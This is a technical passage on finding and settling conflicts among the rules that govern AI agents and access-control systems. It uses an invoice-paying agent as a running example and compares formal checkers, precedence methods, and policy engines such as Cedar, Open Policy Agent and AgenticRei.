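The conflict between R1 and R6 appears only when the formula covers both $3,000 software payments. Let *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the month's software spending before the first payment, after it, and after the second:

*s*₀ = 0, *s*₁ = *s*₀ + 3,000, *s*₂ = *s*₁ + 3,000, *s*₂ ≤ 5,000

The first three statements make *s*₂ equal to 6,000, so the fourth cannot hold. If the invoices were for $1,000 each, it would take six payments to exceed the limit, so a formula that covered only five would miss the conflict. Someone has to choose how many steps to cover, and an "unsat" result proves nothing about longer sequences.

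*MANTRA* (2026) describes a system that builds tests for tool-using agents and uses bounded formulas of this kind. One of its ordering rules requires an agent to check the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to an order. The system turns such rules, and a model of how the tools behave, into formulas over a limited number of steps. If the rules and the model disagree, Z3 can return a sequence of steps where they do.

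Shashank's checker extends each candidate history by one step more than the longest deadline in the rules, so it can detect a conflict before any rule has been broken. In a test on a returns-desk agent with 11 rules, it took 0.18 seconds to find a conflict between a rule to hand off at once and a rule to ask first.

Some conflicts appear only when a checker compares two separate events. In another of Shashank's examples, a shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more and promises that adding items will never lower the amount charged. A $49.99 basket costs $54.98 with shipping, but a $50.00 basket costs $50.00. Each price looks correct on its own, but together they break the promise because the customer pays less for buying more.

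### Searching backwards from a conflict

Event calculus is a logic for reasoning about events and their effects over time. It describes a system using properties that can change, called fluents, and a few basic statements. *Initiates(A, B, T)* means that event *A* at time *T* makes property *B* true from then on, and *terminates* means that an event makes a property false. *Happens* means that an event takes place, and *holdsAt* means that a property is true at a given time. For example, approving an invoice initiates an obligation to pay it. Changing the bank details initiates a ban on payment, and the passing of 14 days terminates the ban.

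Most reasoning of this sort works forwards from events to their results, but abductive reasoning starts with a result and looks for events that would cause it. Charalambides and colleagues made the conflict the result, so the user asks how a conflict could arise and the tool returns a sequence of events that would lead to one. For R1 and R5, the sequence might be that a supplier changes its bank details on day 0, and on day 2 someone approves its invoice, which is due on day 9.

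The demonstration used eight network rules. One required at least 50% of capacity for one class of traffic between 16:00 and 20:00, and another allowed the same class at most 40% between 18:00 and 22:00. The tool reported a conflict and listed the events that lead to it: the clock reaches 16:00 and then 18:00, and the network's planning process runs. Two other rules set a minimum of 60% and a maximum of 50% for a second class. The tool reported no conflict between them, because the first stops applying at 20:00, when the second starts. In total, the tool found four conflicts.

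The tool finds only the kinds of conflict that someone has described in a detection rule. For example, it can find a joint conflict in which three policies together allocate more than 100% of the spare capacity, because an expert foresaw it and wrote a detection rule with places for three policies. A fourth class of traffic would need another detection rule. A search for minimal unsatisfiable subsets isn't limited to a fixed number of policies. However, detection rules can also catch arrangements that are possible to follow but undesirable, such as conflicts of duties.

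### Tracing a conflict back to its sentences

A list of events is little help to a manager who wrote the rules in English and cannot read the formulas. To address this, a framework for AOPL (the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language) links each formal rule to its original English sentence.

AOPL, which Gelfond and Lobo defined in 2008, is a language for writing an agent's rules. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) summarises the kinds of rule it allows and applies it to a nurse-scheduling agent that incurs penalties for breaking rules. A rule can permit or forbid an action, require the agent to take it or refrain from it, or state that the agent has no such obligation. Strict rules have no exceptions, but rules marked "normally" can have them, and a separate statement can rank one such rule above another. Software translates the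 rules into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver computes "answer sets", each a consistent set of conclusions that the program supports.

The framework gives every rule a label and stores the English text under it. The user supplies an action and a description of the current state. The solver works out which rules apply, then looks for one that permits the action and another that forbids it. If it finds both, it returns their English text and the facts that made them apply.

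In its main example, one rule forbids military officers to command missions they authorised, and another permits colonels to do so. The framework reports this conflict to the policy's author. Gelfond and Lobo had instead assumed that both rules allowed exceptions and ranked the colonels' rule higher, which is probably what the author meant. But the person encoding a policy may know much less about the subject than its author, and if that person resolves the conflict in the code, the author never learns about it.

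The checker also ranks mismatches between obligations and authorizations by urgency. The most urgent is an action that the rules both require and forbid, followed by a permitted action that the agent must refrain from, and then a required action that no rule permits or forbids. For gaps, the checker lists each rule about the action and the conditions that kept that rule from applying.

For a payment to Mensah two days after the change of bank details, the framework would return R4 and R5 in their original wording, so an author could correct them without reading any logic. However, it examines one state at a time, so someone must first think of Mensah's case or find it with another search. Its explanations name pairs of rules about a single action, so they would not reveal the conflict among R1, R2 and R3.

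### What a verified checker guarantees

A checker is a program, so it can contain mistakes. St-Martin and Felty proved one checker correct in *A Verified Algorithm for Detecting Conflicts in XACML Access Control Rules*. XACML is a standard language for access-control rules, each of which permits or denies certain requests. They wrote both the checker and its proof in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

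Their checker compares rules field by field. Two time ranges, from *m*₁ to *M*₁ and from *m*₂ to *M*₂, overlap if *m*₁ < *M*₂ and *m*₂ < *M*₁. The overlap runs from the later start to the earlier end. In their example, one rule lets a student into a laboratory from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. A later rule bars students who have broken university policy from every laboratory after 5 p.m., and this student has broken it. The person, place and action match, and the times overlap from 5 p.m. to 11 p.m. Because one rule permits access and the other denies it, the checker reports the pair as a conflict. It found five conflicting pairs among six rules.

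The proof shows that the checker is sound and complete for policies of any length. Soundness means that whenever the checker reports a pair of rules, some request exists that one rule permits and the other denies, so it raises no false alarms. Completeness means that it reports every such pair, so it misses no conflicts. Testing could not prove this for every policy, however many the testers tried.

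A checker can find every conflict among rules that only permit or deny by comparing them in pairs. If a request receives contradictory answers, at least one matching rule permits it and another denies it, and those two rules conflict on their own. Joint conflicts such as the one at 18:00 require an obligation, and these XACML rules contain none. Checking every pair is therefore enough for an access-control list, but it can miss conflicts in an agent's policy, which may include obligations.

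The theorems also cover only part of XACML. That part includes whole numbers, time ranges and combinations with "and", "or" and "not", but leaves out many of the language's functions. At the time of publication, someone also had to translate each policy into Coq by hand, and the proof does not cover that step. If the translator wrote 11 a.m. for 11 p.m., the checker would correctly analyze the mistranslated rule instead of the original.

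An earlier version of the proof relied on a simplifying assumption. When St-Martin and Felty went back to remove it, they found it was inconsistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Coq had accepted the proof even though a few unusual cases depended on the faulty assumption. Correcting those cases required small changes to the checker. Contradictory background facts would cause a similar problem in a solver. Every overlap test would return "unsat", so the policy would appear to have no conflicts.

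### Before deployment or at run time

*Policy conflict analysis for diffserv quality of service management* (Charalambides, Flegkas and colleagues, 2009) presents a tool that checks rules for conflicts both before deployment and at run time. Before deployment, an administrator starts the check and corrects the rules by hand. At run time, the check starts automatically, and the system has to handle any conflict without waiting for a person.

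Checking an agent's policy before deployment need not take long, and a slow check at that stage does no harm. With 2,500 rules of one type, a pairwise search for redundant rules took 39 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. The search time grew with the square of the number of rules. Dividing the same number of rules among two types cut the time by 49%, and among three types by 66%, because the checker could skip most of the work for pairs of different types.

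Other conflicts depend on values that the network calculates as it runs. Suppose one rule raises a service's data rate by 20% when demand grows, and another caps the rate at 100 megabits per second. The rules clash if the current rate is 90, because the increase would take it to 108, but not if it is 80. A check before the network runs could show that a clash is possible, but that is true of almost any increase and cap. Checking at run time is more informative because the actual rate is known. To limit the number of checks, Charalambides and colleagues worked out in advance which actions could cause each conflict, and their tool checks only when one of those actions occurs. They tested the run-time part on an emulated network.

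The invoice agent would benefit from both checks. An early check shows that R1 and R5 can conflict, so the company can add an exception before any supplier goes unpaid, but it does not show how often the conflict will arise. A run-time check uses the actual dates. If it looks ahead, it could flag the problem with the furniture invoice when the invoice is approved on 3 June, before payment is due on 10 June. To catch the conflict between R1 and R6, it has to run when the second $3,000 invoice is approved, while the company can still choose which supplier to pay.

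## Ways to settle a conflict once it is found

A company that finds a conflict among its rules can rewrite them, for instance by adding "unless R5 forbids it" to R1. *Flexible Resolution of Authorisation Conflicts in Distributed Systems* (Dong, Russello and Dulay, 2008) reports Chadha's argument that rewriting is often simpler than devising ways to resolve conflicts, at least when a conflict is peculiar to one application. But someone has to find each conflict first and have the authority to change the text, and an agent's rules come from several authors. A precedence rule is a general principle that decides which of two conflicting rules wins, so it can settle conflicts that nobody has found yet. Lupu and Sloman note that it also spares the company unwanted changes to the rules.

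Nine methods are in common use or have working prototypes. They differ most in the information they need.

| Method | Information it needs | Does a prose policy usually contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prohibition wins | Each rule's modality | Yes, apart from unclear wording |
| The permission wins | Each rule's modality | Partly, because authors leave many permissions unwritten |
| Priority numbers | A number for every rule, on one scale | No |
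| The more specific rule wins | Whether one rule's condition contains the other's | No, but a solver can sometimes work it out |
| The later rule wins | Each rule's date or position | Position yes, date rarely |
| The higher issuer wins | Who wrote each rule, and a ranking of authors | Authors are often known for a file, rarely for a single rule |
| A named ranking of two rules | A decision about that pair | Occasionally, in phrases such as "even if" |
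| A penalty for each broken rule | The cost of breaking each rule | Almost never |
| Referral to a person | Someone with authority, and time to reach them | Sometimes, as "if in doubt, ask" |

### The prohibition wins, or the permission wins

When a permission and a prohibition conflict, early access-control systems such as the Andrew File System apply the prohibition, and many engines still do. Under this principle, the invoice agent does not pay the contractor Mensah two days after a change of bank details, because R5 overrides R4. The usual argument for the principle is that wrongly refusing an action tends to do less harm than wrongly allowing one. The principle also makes powers easy to withdraw, since one new prohibition overrides any number of earlier permissions.

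The drawback is that a permission can never act as an exception. Suppose the company adds a rule allowing the agent to pay a contractor within 14 days of a change of bank details if someone has confirmed the new details by phone. R5 still forbids the payment, so the new rule has no effect. Its author would have to write the exception into R5.

For R1 and R5, the principle determines what the policy engine does but not what happens to the duty to pay. The engine blocks the furniture payment on 10 June, but R1 remains in force and the agent breaks it. None of the six rules covers what should happen next, so the company would need another rule, perhaps to warn the supplier and pay on 15 June. Deontic logicians call a rule that takes effect when someone breaks another rule a contrary-to-duty obligation.

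The principle can't be used to choose between the two $3,000 software invoices. It also doesn't help when two obligations conflict, such as being concise and being thorough, because neither is a prohibition.

Dong and colleagues suggest that giving priority to prohibitions would suit military systems, while giving priority to permissions may suit open systems. If permissions take priority, the invoice agent pays Mensah, which is the kind of payment R5 is meant to stop. The furniture supplier still goes unpaid because R4, the only permission, covers only contractors. The company could add a general permission to pay approved invoices, which an engine that blocks everything by default needs anyway. But that permission would then override R2, R5 and R6 for every approved invoice.

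### Priority numbers

Lupu and Sloman's 1999 paper also considers giving every rule an explicit priority. If R5 has priority 3, R1 has 2 and R6 has 1, the agent withholds the furniture payment but exceeds the software budget to pay both software suppliers. Unlike the two principles above, explicit priorities can also settle a conflict between two obligations.

Numeric priorities work badly when several people assign them. If the finance team scores its rules from 1 to 10 and the security team uses 1 to 100, a minor security rule with a score of 20 overrides every finance rule. Prompt authors sometimes write "IMPORTANT" or put "NEVER" in capitals, which amounts to a scale with two levels. This doesn't settle a conflict between two capitalised rules. Formal systems with two levels have the same problem. In a database model that Dong and colleagues describe, "strong" rules override "weak" ones,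 and the administrators have to make sure that no two strong rules conflict.

### The more specific rule wins

One way to settle a conflict is to let the more specific rule override the more general one, a principle lawyers call *lex specialis*. Most readers apply it without noticing. If one sign bans dogs from a library and another admits guide dogs, they understand that guide dogs may enter.

Under the strict definition, one rule is more specific than another if it applies only in situations where the other also applies, and the other applies in further situations too. A solver can test this by looking for a situation in which the first rule applies and the second does not. The rule about confirming details by phone passes the test against R5 because it covers only contractors whose details changed in the last 14 days, so it would take precedence, as its author intended.

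The solver finds counterexamples in both directions for R4 and R5. R4 alone applies to a contractor whose details have not changed, and R5 alone applies to the furniture supplier. Neither condition contains the other, so the principle can't be used to choose between the rules. People may still feel that one is more specific, but they could reasonably disagree about which, since R4 covers a narrower group of payees and R5 covers a rarer circumstance. The principle doesn't settle R1 against R5 either, because R1 but not R5 covers approved invoices from suppliers with unchanged bank details, and R5 but not R1 covers other payments, such as refunds, to people with new details.

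Ponder2, a policy system that Dong and colleagues use as their case study, measures specificity by counting, so it always reaches an answer. It arranges people and devices in nested groups, like folders on a computer, and each rule links a group of subjects to a group of targets. A rule's distance is the number of levels from the individual subject up to the subject group, plus the number from the individual target up to the target group. The rule with the shorter distance wins. If the distances are equal, the rule whose subject group is closer to the individual subject wins, and if that is equal too, the prohibition wins.

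In their example, a PhD student in a software engineering group wants to use a colour printer called hue. Three of the rules are:

- Everyone in the department may use all printers (distance 5).
- Students in the group may not use colour printers (distance 2).
- Students in the group may use hue (distance 1).

The third rule wins. But the student and the printer each belong to two branches of the hierarchy, so there are four routes between them. Ponder2 settles each route separately and refuses the request if any route ends in a refusal. Here all four allow it, so the student can print. An administrator can also mark a rule "final", which places it above ordinary rules on the same route. Among final rules, the more general one wins, which suits a ban that local managers should not be able to relax.

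The outcome depends on how the groups are arranged. Adding a level can increase one rule's distance but not the other's, which can reverse the outcome even though no rule has changed. A prose policy has no such hierarchy, so anyone who builds one for it is also deciding how conflicts are settled, probably without meaning to.

### The later rule wins, or the higher issuer wins

"Later" can refer to a rule's date or to its place in the text. Courts generally let a newer statute prevail over an older one, but individual rules in a prompt rarely carry dates. Their position is always available, but conventions differ on whether the earlier or later rule wins. Firewalls typically apply the first rule that matches, so earlier rules override later ones. Nobody numbered the invoice rules to set their priority, but their order would decide whether the agent pays Mensah. It pays if the first matching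 rule wins, because R4 then beats R5, and does not pay if the last one wins.

Open Policy Agent's *Orderly versus Disorderly Policies*, a post from the makers of an open-source policy engine, weighs the use of rule order to settle conflicts. Order is convenient in an emergency, because an administrator can block a faulty service by adding one line at the top of the list, without reading the rest. It is much less convenient when two authors combine their rules. Placing author A's list before author B's settles every conflict in A's favour, and neither author learns of the conflict without a separate tool to detect it. Long lists are also hard to understand, since the effect of rule 1,000 depends on the 999 before it. For an agent, a rule's position may reflect little more than the order in which the platform joined its files.

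Ranking the issuers avoids some of this. If a user asks the agent to pay Mensah today and the company outranks the user, R5 prevails, provided the model respects the ranking. But ranking issuers can't settle conflicts within one document. If the finance department wrote all six invoice rules, every conflict among them is a tie. If the security department wrote R5, the company has to rank two departments that normally have no authority over each other. Ranking issuers also ignores what the rules are about, so a higher-ranked platform's default that the agent should finish tasks promptly would override a company's carefully worded exception.

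### Ranking rules by name

A meta-policy can state that R5 overrides R1. This is the most precise of these methods, but someone has to know about the conflict and decide in advance which rule takes priority. People who write rules in prose do this when they write "do not pay anyone with new bank details, even if an invoice is due".

Courteous logic programs, which Grosof introduced in 1997, are a formal way to rank rules. Each rule can have a label, and a statement *overrides(i, j)* gives label *i* priority over label *j*. Dong and colleagues give the example of Tweety, who is a bird, a penguin and a super-penguin. Under one rule birds fly, under another penguins do not, and under a third super-penguins do. If "super-penguin" overrides "penguin" and "penguin" overrides "bird", the program concludes that Tweety flies, because the highest-ranked applicable rule supports that conclusion. The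 ranking must not contain cycles, and the program never derives a contradiction.

When neither of two conflicting rules outranks the other, a courteous program draws neither rule's conclusion. For example, if R4 and R5 are unranked, it concludes neither that the agent may pay Mensah nor that it may not, so the surrounding software has to decide whether to allow the payment.

The labels can also record features of a rule, such as its modality, distance, author or date. An administrator can then write most of the precedence rules described above as a few general *overrides* statements. In the printer example, switching from "the prohibition wins" to "the permission wins" means changing three lines.

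AOPL, the language behind the nurse-scheduling agent, handles unranked rules differently. Tummala and Inclezan (2025) explain in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* that if one "normally" rule permits an action, another forbids it and no ranking separates them, the solver returns two answer sets, one for each rule. They set such policies aside because, in their view, these usually reflect a design flaw. AOPL also ranks authorizations only against authorizations and obligations only against obligations, so to place R5 above R1, the company would have to restate R5 as a duty to refrain from paying. A higher-ranked rule switches off a lower one whenever its own condition holds, so R1 would lapse while R5 applied, and the agent would break no rule by waiting. The record would then show no unmet duty, even though the supplier would still be unpaid.

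Ranking pairs of rules works poorly for joint conflicts. At 18:00, with the $12,000 invoice due at midnight, no two of R1, R2 and R3 conflict on their own, so a ranking that takes effect only when its two rules conflict would never apply. An AOPL-style ranking of R2 above R1 would end the conflict, but it would also excuse the agent from paying at 10 a.m., when it could ask for the sign-off. The company needs a statement that covers all three rules, for example that R3 gives way when a payment due that night needs a signature.

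Chomicki, Lobo and Naqvi resolve conflicts with monitors that cancel actions. Events trigger rules, the rules produce a set of actions, and separate constraints forbid certain combinations of actions, of any size. The monitor cancels actions until no forbidden combination remains, keeping as many as it can. Given a constraint against paying both $3,000 software invoices in the same month, it would cancel one payment. Cancelling either one satisfies the constraint, so the company still needs a way to choose between the suppliers. Another type of monitor ignores a triggering event, as if one of the invoices had never been approved.

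### A penalty for each broken rule

Tummala and Inclezan extend AOPL with penalties, so that an agent that cannot obey every rule can look for the plan with the fewest total penalty points. Each penalty statement assigns points for breaking a particular rule, and the number can depend on the severity of the breach. In their traffic example, driving less than 10 mph over the limit on a slow road adds one point, and driving 20 mph or more over it adds three. Tummala and Inclezan assume that subject experts and ethics specialists will set the numbers together.

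The agent's controller also chooses between two modes. In non-emergency mode the planner minimises penalties first and time second, and in emergency mode it does the reverse. On one route with a "Do not enter" sign and a stopped school bus, the emergency plan took 30 units of time and incurred 15 penalty points, while the non-emergency plan took 67 units and incurred none.

The emergency mode puts time first, so no penalty, however large, would make the car stop for pedestrians if driving on were quicker. Tummala and Inclezan therefore added a hard limit that rejects any plan that breaks a rule protecting pedestrians or school-bus passengers. In one test, an earlier system drove on while people were crossing, but the new one stopped even in emergency mode.

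Planning was quick in small cases. In a domain of nine rooms with locked doors and fires, every run averaged under half a second. The traffic scenarios took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds with six possible speeds, and the three scenarios with eleven speeds took 12.6 to 18.6 seconds.

For the invoice agent, suppose the penalty is 2 points for each day a payment is late, 1 point for calling the finance director out of hours, and 20 points for breaking R2 or R5. Waiting until 15 June to pay the furniture supplier makes the payment five days late, a penalty of 10 points, so the agent waits. At 18:00 the breach with the smallest penalty is calling the director, at 1 point. That seems sensible, and nobody had to foresee the three-way conflict to get that answer.

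Suppose the furniture invoice is approved on 2 June and due on 3 June. Waiting until 15 June would make the payment 12 days late and add 24 penalty points, so the agent breaks R5 and pays two days after the change of bank details. A fraudster who writes the invoice also chooses its due date, and could pick one that makes paying immediately the breach with the smaller penalty. The company could raise the penalty for breaking R5 or make R5 a hard limit, but it would have to notice the problem first. It cannot derive any of these penalties from the prose rules.

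### Referral to a person

A person can use information that the rules leave out. If the agent reports the furniture conflict on 3 June, someone has a week to phone the supplier on a known number and check the new details. The company also has to name someone who may waive R5.

Referring a conflict to a person fails when that person cannot be reached. At 18:00, for example, R3 forbids the agent to contact the person whose decision it needs. The engine also requires a default to use until an answer arrives. A decision about one invoice does not resolve the conflict for the next one unless somebody turns the decision into a rule.

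Frequent referrals may not last either. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes "authority creep" in financial firms. A firm deploys an agent as a cautious assistant, then gradually relaxes the requirements for human confirmation until the agent acts with far more authority than anyone decided to give it.

### What three policy engines do

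XACML, the standard access-control language, lets policy authors choose how conflicts are settled. OASIS, which publishes the standard, defines several "combining algorithms", and authors choose one of these for each policy or set of policies, or define their own. The table applies six of the standard algorithms to three payments: one to Mensah two days after the change of bank details, one to the furniture supplier on 10 June, and one for the unapproved $400 stationery invoice that no rule covers. It assumes that each authorization among the invoice rules is a separate XACML policy, that the policies are in the same order as the rules, and that each policy's "target" contains the rule's whole condition.

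| Combining algorithm | Mensah (R4 and R5 apply) | Furniture (R5 applies) | Stationery (no rule applies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Deny | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Deny | Not applicable |
| First-applicable | Permit | Deny | Not applicable |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate | Deny | Not applicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Deny | Permit |

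The outcomes for Mensah and the stationery firm depend on which of the six algorithms is used, but the furniture payment is refused under all of them. R1 has no effect, because an XACML rule can only permit or deny a request. XACML's "obligations" are actions that the enforcing software must perform along with a decision, and it must deny access if it cannot perform them. They cannot cause a payment that nobody has requested.

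"Only-one-applicable" is the closest of the six to referral, since it reports a problem instead of choosing which policy prevails. It is a crude test for conflict, though, because it returns "indeterminate" whenever two policies apply, even if both would have permitted the request.

In Cedar, a single matching "forbid" rule always overrides any number of "permit" rules, and a request that matches no rule is denied. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's authorizer behaves this way and that the order of the rules does not affect the decision. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the same model governs an agent's tool calls, and conditions can refer to a tool's parameters, such as the amount of a payment. Decisions are easy to predict, but rule writers have to put every exception to a prohibition inside the prohibition itself, in an "unless" clause.

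Open Policy Agent has no built-in preference between permissions and prohibitions. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that "allow" and "deny" have no special meaning in its language, Rego. An author who wants prohibitions to win adds a rule that grants a request if "allow" holds and "deny" does not. The order of statements matters only if the author links them with the keyword "else", which makes the first match win.

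Rego stops with a run-time error when two rules give a single decision different values. Open Policy Agent's *eval_conflict_error* illustrates this with two rules for finding a user's first name. One reads it from its own field, and the other takes the first word of the full name. They give the same result until a record has "Johan" as the first name and "John Doe" as the full name. Such a policy can work for months or years before it fails, so the absence of errors is weak evidence that the rules are compatible.

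Joshi and colleagues write that Open Policy Agent resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads bundles, which are packages of rules and data. According to its documentation, however, Open Policy Agent does not guarantee any loading order for bundles from several sources, and conflicting bundles may put the engine into an error state. Joshi and colleagues describe Cedar's fixed principle accurately.

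### AgenticRei

AgenticRei (Joshi and colleagues, June 2026) applies an older policy language, Rei, to AI agents. Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and "dispensations", which release an agent from an obligation. It also has meta-policies that rank one named rule above another.

The system intercepts each tool call or message to another agent and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. A logic engine outside the language model then permits the action, prohibits it, or denies it by default. Any internal failure also results in denial. If the engine permits an action that carries an obligation, the system records the obligation with a deadline, tells the agent about it, and raises an alert if the deadline passes. The engine can guarantee that the agent receives the obligation, but not that the agent fulfills it.

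Their fullest example is a payments agent with four rules:

- The agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
- It may pay if it holds an approval credential from the treasury authority.
- Once it has permission to pay, it must file a report with the financial regulator within 15 days.
- A waiver removes the duty to report if the other party is legally exempt.

One ranking places the second rule above the first, and another places the waiver above the duty to report. Joshi and colleagues argue that this guards against authority creep, because raising the threshold for a high-value payment becomes a recorded policy change rather than an adjustment to a setting.

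The company could also use a waiver to deal with the duty left unmet under "the prohibition wins", releasing the agent from R1's deadline for as long as R5 blocks a payment. It would still want the agent to warn the supplier. That duty is harder to add because it should follow from an action that the engine blocks, and duties in the published examples follow from permitted actions.

In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. The logic query accounted for less than one millisecond, and most of the rest was communication between programs. The delay would be negligible for an agent making a payment. The measurements do not include the time to check signatures on credentials, because the prototype only compares the issuer's name with a list of trusted issuers.

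### Could a simpler engine express the export example?

Joshi and colleagues claim that engines with flat lists of rules cannot express another of their examples. In it, an organisation forbids exporting regulated datasets. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from the organisation's compliance authority, and a meta-policy ranks the permission above the prohibition. Everything else is denied by default.

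Cedar can produce the same decisions with two rules. The version below assumes each request has an issuer field, which is blank if the agent has no valid credential.

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
when { resource.regulated }
unless { context.issuer == "acme-compliance" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"export", resource)
when { resource.regulated && context.issuer == "acme-compliance" };
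```

With a credential from the compliance authority, the first rule does not match and the second allows the export. With no credential, or one from another issuer, the first rule blocks it. If the dataset is unregulated, neither rule matches and Cedar denies the export by default, as AgenticRei does. The second rule would be enough by itself, because both systems deny whatever no rule permits. The first rule matters only if someone later adds a broader permission to export.

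Joshi and colleagues say a flat list cannot express the policy because the policy itself names the trusted issuer and because a meta-policy resolves the conflict. But the Cedar rules also name the trusted issuer. The meta-policy changes how the policy is written but not what it decides, since the Cedar version has no conflict left to resolve.

The Cedar version is harder to maintain and audit. Suppose head office owns the prohibition and the compliance team owns the exception. In Rei, the compliance team can add a permission and a ranking without touching head office's text, and head office can control who may add rankings. In Cedar, someone has to edit the prohibition for each new exception. Rei's record of a decision can also show which ranking allowed the export. Two short rules and a ranking are also closer to the sentences people originally wrote, so an auditor can check them against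 those sentences more easily.

The claim is stronger for the payments agent. Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so it cannot impose or waive a duty to file a report. Open Policy Agent can return other values, including a list of duties, but separate software would have to track the deadlines. AgenticRei also uses a separate component to track them.

AgenticRei does not help a company discover which rules need ranking. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei currently lacks static analysis, which would check the rules before they are used. The company would have to find the conflict between R4 and R5 another way, or wait until a contractor with new bank details sent an invoice.

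## How a language model turns prose rules into formal ones

Several systems now use a language model to turn prose rules into formal ones. They differ in detail but take much the same steps.

### From a sentence to code

Suppose the company's finance handbook puts R2 and R5 into one sentence, after a line of background:

> Fraudsters often pose as suppliers. Never pay anyone whose bank details changed in the last 14 days or pay more than $10,000 on one invoice without the finance director's sign-off.

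The translator first has to find the text that sets requirements. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Policy-to-Tests that can do this with fixed patterns before a model reads anything. It looks for words of obligation, signs of an exception, named actors, numbers and deadlines, so it would probably keep the handbook's second sentence and drop the first. This filter saves money, but it can miss an obligation that lacks such words or runs across several bullet points. The model worked best when it read whole paragraphs at a time. Single sentences led to rules that lacked nearby qualifiers, and overlapping windows of text led to repeated rules.

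The handbook's sentence contains two rules, and splitting it means deciding whether "without the finance director's sign-off" applies only to large payments or to both halves. If it applies to both, the director can release the furniture supplier's $4,000 on 10 June, and R1 and R5 conflict only when the director refuses or can't be reached. R5, as written in the list of six, has no such exception. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case from a music-sharing app. One rule lets band members download tracks, and the next is "The producer may also download any track". Together, they could allow downloads by anyone who is either a band member or the producer, or only by someone who is both.

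The translator next chooses each rule's modality. R2 and R5 are both prohibitions, but R2 could also be written as a permission to pay more than $10,000 once the director has signed off. If the engine blocks any action that no rule permits, both versions of R2 stop a $12,000 payment without sign-off. But if someone later adds a general permission to pay approved invoices, only the prohibition still stops the payment, because one matching permission is otherwise enough to allow it.

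In the examples in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS's tool turned a requirement that a supervisor approve refunds over $500 into a prohibition with an exception, but it turned a ban on transfers for unverified callers into a permission for verified ones. A later rule permitting all transfers under $100 would then let unverified callers make them.

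The translator then fills in a fixed set of fields for each rule.

| Field | R2 | R5 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the agent | the agent |
| Modality | forbids | forbids |
| Action | pay | pay |
| Target | an invoice | any payee |
| Condition | the amount is over $10,000 | the bank details changed in the last 14 days |
| Exception | the finance director has signed off | none |

The $10,000 is now in the condition rather than the action, because the agent pays every amount with the same tool. R2 therefore has the same action as R1 and R5, which helps a checker that compares rules by their form. Policy-to-Tests stops at about this point. Its fields for requirements, conditions and exceptions contain ordinary English, and it has no separate field for modality, so an engineer or another program still has to write the code.

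To write the code, the translator has to connect these phrases to things the engine can observe. Suppose the agent pays through a tool called pay_invoice, which takes an invoice number, a payee and an amount. "Pay" becomes a call to that tool, and $10,000 becomes a limit on the amount, provided the tool takes amounts in dollars, not cents. R5 also covers refunds, so if the agent has a separate refund tool, the rule needs a second copy for that tool.

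The tool has no input for the sign-off or the age of the bank details. AWS's tool and the pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) both derive their vocabulary automatically from the agent's tool descriptions, which follow a standard format called the Model Context Protocol. Any fact missing from those descriptions has to come from elsewhere. In AutoCedar, the model proposes the missing field, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves or rejects it.

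That review matters because every later check uses the same vocabulary and so cannot detect a badly chosen field. In the music app, a field that records only whether someone is a "band member" would let members of any band download the album. The same mistake is possible with R2, where the sign-off must be for the specific invoice, not just any invoice.

Suppose the company's own software supplies the two missing facts with each request. The Cedar code might then be:

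```
// R2
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
when { context.amount > 10000 }
unless { context.director_signed_this_invoice };

// R5
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
when { context.days_since_bank_change < 14 };
```

A compiler checks that the code is well formed and that every name in it exists. If it finds an error, the model receives the message and tries again, up to three times in Mondl and colleagues' pipeline. The compiler would not catch a wrong number, such as 40 in place of 14.

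### What the target language can hold

Cedar evaluates one request at a time. According to InfoQ (2026), the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened before it, and both audits and automated reasoning depend on this. But it also means Cedar cannot describe a series of actions. Even R2 is affected, because the code above would allow an agent to pay a $12,000 invoice in two instalments of $6,000.

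AWS built an extension of Cedar called Dogwood for rules about what has already happened. Following the pattern of AWS's refund example, R2 might become:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"pay_invoice", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 10000 }
unless temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"request_signoff"::response{
        input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id,
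        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The exception now checks for an earlier sign-off on the same invoice, so nobody has to supply that fact separately. Dogwood can also add up amounts, which another rule could use to detect the two instalments.

AWS's *Temporal policies* documents tight limits on these rules. A condition can cover only events from the past 24 hours within the same session, so if the director signed off two days ago, the agent has to ask again. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and every total restarts from zero in a new session. One engine can hold up to 25 of these rules.

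| Rule | Cedar | Dogwood, as AWS runs it |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Pay approved invoices by the due date. | No | No |
| R2. No payment over $10,000 without sign-off. | For single payments, if the request includes the sign-off | Also for instalments, within one session and 24 hours |
| R3. Do not contact the director out of hours unless urgent. | Time of day only | Time of day only |
| R4. Contractors may be paid on the day of arrival. | If the request includes the payee's type and the arrival date | Same |
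| R5. No payment within 14 days of new bank details. | If the request includes the date of the change | Same |
| R6. No more than $5,000 a month on software. | If the request includes the month's total | Same, because its own totals cover 24 hours at most |

R3 translates poorly for two reasons. Dogwood cannot refer to days of the week or public holidays, so an encoding of "office hours" would treat Sunday at 11 a.m. like Monday at 11 a.m. And "urgent" is a judgement about the situation, but the engine receives only a tool's name and its inputs.

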